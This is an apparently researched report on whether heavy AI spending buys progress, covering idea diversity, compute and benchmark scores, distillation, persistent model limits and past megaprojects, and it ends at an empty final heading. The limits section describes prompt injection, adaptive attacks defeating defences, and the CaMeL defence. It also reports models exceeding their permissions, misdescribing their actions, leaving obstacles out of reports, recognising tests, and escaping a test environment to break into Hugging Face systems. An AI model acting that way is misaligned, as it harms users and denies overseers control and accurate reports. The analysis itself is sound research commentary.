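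Lu and colleagues measured the supply of ideas by counting nouns. A noun counts as an idea once it has appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it drops out after failing to meet that standard for three years. The number of nouns in use grew after AlexNet and again after the transformer, but each time it later fell below the level a fitted growth curve predicted. The shortfall was larger after the transformer. A similar decline may have begun with large language models, though they say the period since 2022 is too short to be sure. They found the same cycle in structural biology after two major advances.

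Counting single nouns is a crude way to measure ideas. It would probably have missed the transformer, the most important idea in the dataset, because "attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words long before 2017. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases, which makes the change in vocabulary more convincing. But researchers can still describe a new method in familiar words or invent a new term for an old one.

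The data can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing either, because computing power, investment and commercial demand were all growing at the same time (Popular AI, 2026, *Study of 7.2 million papers*). The study also leaves out unpublished research inside companies, which is where much of the money goes. Those companies may be testing a wider or narrower range of ideas than the published papers suggest.

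It is also unclear whether the narrowing will delay the next breakthrough. Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on a successful method can be efficient, but they worry about what will be left when it stops working. They date AlexNet, the transformer and large language models about five years apart. Three breakthroughs are too few to establish a trend, but the gaps between them have not grown so far.

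## Do the companies that spend most have the best models?

The companies that spend most do not reliably have the best models. In late 2026 the three companies with the highest-scoring models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all had access to enormous computing power, but so did xAI and Meta, whose best models scored lower. Some Chinese companies came close to the leaders on particular tests, apparently on much smaller budgets.

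### Computing power and test scores

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* scores each model by a weighted average of nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The table compares the scores at the end of October with a rough indicator of each company's spending. The data-centre figures, in megawatts (MW) of power for computing, come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

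| Company | Best model | Score | Indicator of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $91 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 (Alphabet) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1,037 MW at New Carlisle, built by Amazon |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 824 MW at Stargate Abilene |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | $72 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | No comparable figure |
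| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 35 | 946 MW at Colossus 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | No comparable figure |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | No comparable figure |

*Scores as of 30 October 2026 and largest operating data centres as of 6 November. Capital expenditure is from company accounts.*

The ranking of the top models changed within three weeks. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, which left Google third, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the top models tied at 62, thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's lead therefore depended partly on using more inference compute per answer.

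The ranking of data centres is uncertain too. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so any of the three sites could be the largest. A company with several medium-sized sites may have more computing power than one with a single huge site.

Nor does the owner of a data centre always use it. Amazon has the largest capital budget of any technology firm, but Artificial Analysis lists its Nova models without a score on the current index. Amazon's biggest AI site serves Anthropic. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to xAI. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, and some sources call it SpaceXAI.)

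### Companies that spent heavily and fell behind

xAI is the clearest exception to the pattern. Colossus 2 was the second-largest operating data centre on Epoch AI's November ranking, but Grok 4.7 scored 24 points less than Google's best model in October.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On 1 September, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the index from Artificial Analysis (2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and only five points behind the leader. Grok 4.7 also did better than Gemini 4 Carbon on office work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). So xAI has a competitive model for some jobs, but its computing power has not given it the best model overall.

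Meta's worst setback came in April 2025 with Llama 4, a family of models it had trained on a cluster of more than 100,000 advanced chips. Meta announced that a version of Maverick, one of these models, had come second on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But that version was experimental and adapted for conversation. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which had nearly two trillion parameters.

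Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to run a new AI laboratory, and recruited researchers by offering them very high pay. In 2026 it replaced Llama with a new family of models called Muse. In early September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol and five below the leaders.

Meta's chips didn't prevent the failure of Llama 4, but its wealth paid for a more successful attempt with new staff and methods. A start-up might not have got a second chance after one failed model. Meta was also buying more chips throughout this period, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new staff.

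Google fell behind in 2026 despite spending more than Meta. It shelved a flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and in early September Artificial Analysis ranked Google behind six other developers. Less than two months later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. Google can't have built the computing power for that model in two months, so its September ranking was a poor measure of what its investment could produce. A company's rank on any date depends partly on when it last released a model.

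### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Comparing two models from the same company removes some of the differences between firms. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did much better on most difficult tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5.

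Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had changed what it used compute for. GPT-4.5 was mainly an attempt to improve a model through more pretraining. By 2025, OpenAI could get more improvement for its money by applying reinforcement learning to a smaller model. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and chips. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

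The larger model kept one advantage, its recall of facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right, while GPT-5 without web search got about 55%, even when it reasoned before answering. This fits the idea that a larger network can store more facts. GPT-5 also uses inference compute to reason, so comparing the two models shows only that a model can be better with less *training* compute. It doesn't show that OpenAI as a whole made progress by spending less, because its research budget was growing quickly.

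### What DeepSeek's training cost leaves out

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those chip-hours amount to about 57 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb it needed

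6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, well within an H800's capacity. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most tests.

But the $5.576 million figure leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent to be able to train V3. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments with the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At $30,000 each, a typical price for chips in this class, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, 11 times the reported training cost. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, though the fund used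 some of the hardware for other work.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute at three other companies. If V3 took a similar share of DeepSeek's, the company's research compute would have cost roughly $25–58 million in total, still less than half of the lowest estimate for training GPT-4.5 alone.

Other low figures are harder to check. According to a report quoted by Willison, an anonymous source told CNBC that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, cost $4.6 million to train, but CNBC could not verify this. In the same month, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a model as large as the leading ones at hundreds of millions of dollars. None of these figures covers everything a company spent to reach that point.

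### How followers spend less

A company trying to catch up can avoid many of the leader's costs. It can read published research, download released models, and skip approaches that have already failed. Methods also improve. If efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a model one year later takes about 36% of the original compute, and two years later about 13%.

A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba when it published R1, its reasoning model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the smaller model brought its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, to 47%, while training it on examples that R1 had helped to produce brought the score to 72.6%.

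Some companies may distill competitors' models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the allegation is true, part of what Anthropic spent on Claude helped train its competitors' models. But distillation needs a strong model to learn from, so if every company relied on it, there would soon be no new improvements to copy.

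The gap between leaders and followers has often been short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In early June 2026, only two developers had a model scoring above 50 on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-July, six did. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came third overall, three points behind the leader.

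The gap then seemed to widen sharply. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its tests on 27 October, the best open model's deficit grew from three points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. Models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

Followers may have trained their models to do well on familiar tests. About 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which makes such training harder. But the gap was widest on two tests that aren't private: HLE-Diamond, which covers expert knowledge and reasoning, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Kimi scored 37% and 34% on them, while the best models scored 68% and 63%. Both tests were new to the index, so developers had probably had little time to prepare for them. The followers may simply be weaker in science and expert knowledge.

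More inference compute doesn't explain the whole gap either. At about 60 cents per task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32. The comparison is imperfect because the prices customers pay include profit margins, which may differ between the two companies.

Followers do much better on some kinds of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex computer tasks. On a separate set of tasks from 44 occupations, Kimi K3.1 Pro was practically level with Claude Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was level with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

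The differences may also matter little to ordinary users. In Arena's ranking for 16–22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 1527, and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A 39-point lead means people would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's about 56% of the time. OpenAI had no model in Arena's top ten, though it came second on Artificial Analysis' index.

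### Is heavy spending necessary or sufficient?

Heavy spending does not guarantee the best model. xAI had one of the world's largest data centres and Amazon had the largest capital budget, but neither has led the current index. Meta and Google both fell behind and then recovered. Their recoveries are consistent with the view that a rich company will eventually catch up, but testing that view would require setting a time limit for xAI and Amazon to do so.

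The case that heavy spending is necessary is stronger, but only for leading across a wide range of tasks. Benaich called the frontier a three-company race in October, and all three companies use computing power on a scale that few others can afford. A company can spend much less and still reach the level the leaders held some months earlier, and can even win on particular tests. If a developer with a small budget took first place on the overall index without copying from a stronger model, heavy spending would no longer look necessary for leading across many tasks.

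The comparison can't establish how much spending matters. Only three companies in the table have a data-centre figure, and with three companies the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Capital expenditure also covers chips that Google rents to cloud customers and that Meta uses to choose advertisements and posts. Training budgets would be a better measure, but most companies keep them secret.

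A good model can also lead to higher spending, because it attracts customers and investors whose money can buy more computing power. Anthropic had Claude before it had New Carlisle, so its high score is not simply a result of having the largest data centre. The fairest test would compare each model's quality with what its company spent on research and training before releasing it, but only the companies have those spending figures.

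## Which limits have resisted the spending?

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the weaknesses that stop customers from handing work to their models, but five of these have lasted through the spending boom. Models confidently give false answers, follow instructions that strangers have hidden in web pages, and sometimes take actions nobody authorised. They are also unreliable at long, loosely specified jobs, and they don't learn anything lasting from their work. Models are clearly improving on some of these weaknesses, but on others it is hard to tell whether the spending has helped.

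### Confident false statements

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer as though it were certain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

Part of the problem comes from pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's mathematics implies that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

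Developers then make the problem worse by how they score models. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues suggest awarding one point for a right answer and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would score −1 on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), which is worse than the zero for "I don't know".

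Abstaining can greatly reduce the number of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test penalises wrong answers. It also measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so 88% of the time. Three months later Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved greatly, but still did so 50% of the time. Models released since then may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination tests on cases that users had flagged. These tests can show whether OpenAI has fixed known failures, but not how often the model errs in ordinary use.

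Scaling helps with part of the problem, since a larger network can store more facts, but no network will store all of them, and a larger model still has to detect when it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues think changing how benchmarks score answers would encourage this, and the change would cost very little. But a company that followed their advice might lose customers to a rival whose model always gives an answer, which could explain why the change hasn't happened faster.

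LeCun thinks language models produce false answers because they predict text one token at a time, so each token adds a chance of error and the errors build up. The mathematics in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't depend on next-token prediction or on the transformer. If it is right, a new architecture would also produce false answers unless its developers rewarded it for admitting ignorance.

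### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across text that an attacker wrote for it, and follow it instead of the user's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because language models take in the user's request and the material they are reading as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the network's basic design firmly separates commands from information. The model has to tell them apart using what it learned in training. Database software once had a similar weakness, which programmers can now prevent by sending commands and data separately.

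Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. The same month, OpenAI compared the problem to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI has reason to sound optimistic about its products, so its statement is fairly strong evidence that the company doesn't expect spending to remove the weakness.

Spending has reduced the risk of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content such as a web page hijack an AI agent. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that controls a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. That November, the company reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The tests had changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic said that even 1% was a meaningful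 risk. If each hostile page had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an agent that read 100 of them would be hijacked at least once about 63% of the time.

Low attack success rates in a company's own tests may not last either. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had let through almost no attacks in their original published tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Models have become better at resisting known attacks, but there is no clear trend of improvement against attackers who adapt.

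Some researchers have stopped relying on the model to resist prompt injection and have redesigned the software around it. In CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break the rules. The design is a new idea that owes little to scale, but someone has to write the rules, and CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, against 84% for an unprotected agent.

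### Keeping to the authorised task

A model can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

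A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed progress on this problem. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it said the model judged the limits of a task better than earlier models and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 to handle more complex tasks with less human help, but the company's own tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. This is evidence against assuming that more capable models will stay within their instructions because they better understand what the user wants.

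OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. When a user's intention is unclear, the new model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. For unsupervised work, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and to ask before doing anything irreversible. An agent needs to ask often enough to avoid overstepping, but not so often that it saves its user little time.

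GPT-6.2, the replacement, is not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is a weaker guide to what it will do at work. So the three versions released or tested between September and November show no steady improvement.

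OpenAI has put more people on the problem. Its November report, *Research acceleration*, says that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access limits the harm a model can do during training, but customers often need agents that can use the internet.

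Even a low rate of overstepping matters at this scale. A model that exceeded its instructions in one task out of 1,000 would do so 1,000 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

### Long, loosely specified work

METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic's research, also publishes the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate from the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

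success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

This horizon has grown exponentially. METR's newest results, from 20 November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

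#### Naam's comparison with real work

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks such figures greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

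Naam extrapolated those benchmark estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that every five points double the time horizon. But the gap doesn't depend entirely on that extrapolation. In early 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, even though Mythos was an older model from another company.

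METR had warned about much of this. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference here would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, that agents do worse on messier ones, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar criticism of tasks that a program scores. METR and Naam therefore agree that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an employee's eight-hour job, though they disagree more about the trend.

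Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time, grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. OpenAI's headline result is more encouraging. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both accounts can be right, because fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two rates for each month gives very different growth in the horizon at different levels of reliability.

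| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | × 4.6 |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | × 2.6 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | × 1.3 |

*Calculated from OpenAI's published success rates, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range of task lengths.*

At METR's latest pace, horizons would have grown nearly fourfold in those seven months. By this calculation, OpenAI's agents kept up with that pace only on work they usually fail, while the length of task they can do reliably hardly changed. The bottom row is the least certain because it extends the curve to much shorter tasks than the two published ranges cover, but it fits Naam's finding.

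OpenAI warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates understate the progress if employees handed over harder work as the models improved, but overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Running agents more often is an obvious way to spend money on the problem. Agents' working time per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. The median researcher's daily use would cost $2,400 at list prices. But repetition helps only on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

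#### Work that requires judgment

METR's November update added open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

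OpenAI's researchers report similar weaknesses. In September the company announced that its agents could do clearly specified research jobs that would take a skilled person a few days, according to *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026). But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge which research is worthwhile, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

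There are early signs that AI is starting to contribute research ideas. Researchers credited people with every main idea they named in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining. For GPT-6.2, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). These are a few employees' recollections of their employer's product, so they are weak evidence.

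People who expect scaling to solve the problem point to the speed of AI research. thezvi sees no clear bottleneck in METR's study of Anthropic, and says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people. Models can therefore accelerate research a great deal while remaining unreliable on their own. Naam concedes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so, and he doesn't claim that progress will stop.

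### Learning from experience after training

METR's comparison with a new employee points to another limit, which is that models don't learn a job by doing it as people do. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out during a task is lost afterwards unless someone stores it.

Developers usually get round this with software that saves a summary of earlier work and adds it to the text the model reads next time. This works well for facts and preferences, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. In 2025, Patel compared this approach to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once and write instructions for the next.

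The alternative is to keep changing the model's parameters, but new learning tends to overwrite old knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a 2025 paper from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, measured this forgetting in a small model. When the researchers taught the model new facts by adjusting all its parameters, its score on older factual questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small part of its memory most relevant to the new facts, it learned as much and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

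*Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper from MIT, had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. The model later answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without access to it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. The gains in both experiments came from new methods, but neither experiment shows that those methods would work in a frontier model that has to keep learning for months.

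No widely accepted measure tracks this ability from year to year, so its trend is unclear. Companies also have practical reasons for caution. Keeping separate parameters for every customer would be expensive, and a company's safety test results would no longer apply to a model that had changed since testing.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models might do most jobs without learning on the job, because they can read so much material at once. He thought there was a good chance of solving the rest within a year or two. Sutton and LeCun regard the lack of such learning as a basic gap in language models. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly also implies that a model would need far too many examples to learn a job as it went along.

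### Does the lack of an automatic check explain the list?

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the result, so these limits may persist because no program can grade the work involved. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued in May 2026 that current techniques probably work best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where formal verification applies. This difficulty with grading explains the trouble with loosely specified work quite well. It also explains part of the trouble with authorisation, because users often leave the limits of a task unstated and a program can't check the model's actions against them.

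Prompt injection has resisted the spending even though tests for it can be automated. A program can easily record whether an agent followed hidden instructions, such as one to send a file to a stranger. Companies have a strong motive to use this check, but attackers can change their methods after training has ended. An automatic check is much more useful in mathematics, where the rules of proof don't change in response to the model.

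Some of OpenAI's figures also seem to conflict with the explanation that AI does best where results are easy to check. Between August and October, its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 25% of those involving code that runs and serves models. Testing code is usually easier than grading a message, so the explanation would predict the opposite order. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, or OpenAI may have judged the messages more leniently.

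Reading an analogue clock is even easier to check, but R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* also reports that the best model on ClockBench succeeded only about half the time. Poor vision may be part of the reason. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. But companies have little reason to spend much on reading clocks, so this failure is weaker evidence than prompt injection that some limits resist spending.

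Models still make confident false statements, even though a program can easily compare a short factual answer with the correct one. Having a check isn't enough if it rewards the wrong thing, and the usual scoring gives models no reason to stop guessing.

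## What happened when large sums were put into other technical problems?

After the first Moon landing in July 1969, a New York Times columnist suggested that the same concentration of effort might bring similar success on "some useful earthly project". *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) quotes him and others who drew the same lesson. The United States spent heavily on cancer from 1971, Japan on reasoning computers from 1982, and technology and car firms on self-driving cars from 2009. None of these efforts succeeded as quickly as Apollo. Four cases are too few to give a success rate for big technical programmes, but their differences help explain when heavy spending succeeds.

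### Apollo

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade ended. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the country spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest more than twice that in 2026 alone, though much of the money is for running existing services.

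NASA had not yet put anyone into space when Kennedy was considering a Moon landing, but engineers already knew roughly what it would take. The Army and the Air Force had both drawn up detailed plans, and a NASA task force had concluded that a landing by 1967 was feasible. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that a landing would require a tenfold improvement on existing rockets, and that with a crash programme it could happen in 1967 or 1968.

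Kennedy also picked the goal partly because experts thought the country could reach it. In a memo of 20 April 1961, he asked for a space programme "in which we could win". The Moon was attractive because getting there required a much bigger rocket, which the Soviet Union did not have either. Apollo is therefore weak evidence about problems that governments or firms choose for their importance, whether or not anyone knows how to solve them.

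Money still affected the speed. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) projects that Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing. Apollo had spent about $290 billion by its first landing, in 2025 dollars, and got there in about eight years. Artemis began in 2017 and was still working towards a landing in its ninth year, even though its engineers knew that the task was possible.

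### The war on cancer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. It authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. By 2009 the National Cancer Institute had spent about $105 billion, according to The New York Times.

The American cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, rose until 1991. By 2022 it had fallen by about a third from that peak, which the American Cancer Society says meant about 4.5 million fewer deaths. Much of the fall came from people giving up smoking, so it can't all be credited to research spending.

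The share of cancer patients who live at least five years after diagnosis has also risen, from about half in the mid-1970s to about 70%. But earlier diagnosis can raise this share even when treatment doesn't improve. Someone who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if they were diagnosed at 64, but not if they were diagnosed at 67.

Biologists understood little about the causes of cancer in 1971. They did not learn until 1976 that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when damaged or altered. Discoveries of this kind led to drugs such as imatinib, which blocks the abnormal protein behind one form of leukaemia and reached American patients in 2001. This supports the view that some obstacles require basic research, though in this case it took 30 years.

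However, effective treatments sometimes came before understanding. In 1965 a biophysicist testing electric fields on bacteria noticed that platinum from his electrodes stopped the cells from dividing. Doctors later found that a platinum compound, cisplatin, could cure most advanced testicular cancers, long before anyone understood the disease well.

For decades, members of the US Congress and patients' groups have tended to want money for promising treatments, while biomedical researchers have wanted it for basic biology, according to *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012). Drug companies have sided with the researchers, partly because publicly funded treatments might compete with their own products.

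### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, translate and hold conversations. The machines would use logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. For example, a computer given the rule that parents are older than their children and the fact that Aiko is Ken's mother would deduce that Aiko is older than Ken. The project aimed for at least 100 million such deductions a second, roughly a thousand times more than good machines of the time could make.

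The project cost over ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at the time. Its engineers built computers with hundreds of processors working in parallel and, by their own account, reached the lower end of the speed target. But the machines could not converse or translate as planned, and companies found few uses for them. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that they could do much of the same work more cheaply. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

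Logic programming already worked in 1982, and engineers had good ideas about how to speed it up. Nobody knew whether faster deduction would let a computer understand language, and it didn't, because people still had to write all the rules. Computers later became many times faster than the project had hoped for, and logic programs running on them still couldn't hold a conversation, so the project's small budget, well under 1% of Apollo's after inflation, probably doesn't explain the failure. Language models eventually did converse, by learning from text. The project is therefore a fairly clear case in which more computing power didn't solve the problem until researchers changed the method.

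### Self-driving cars

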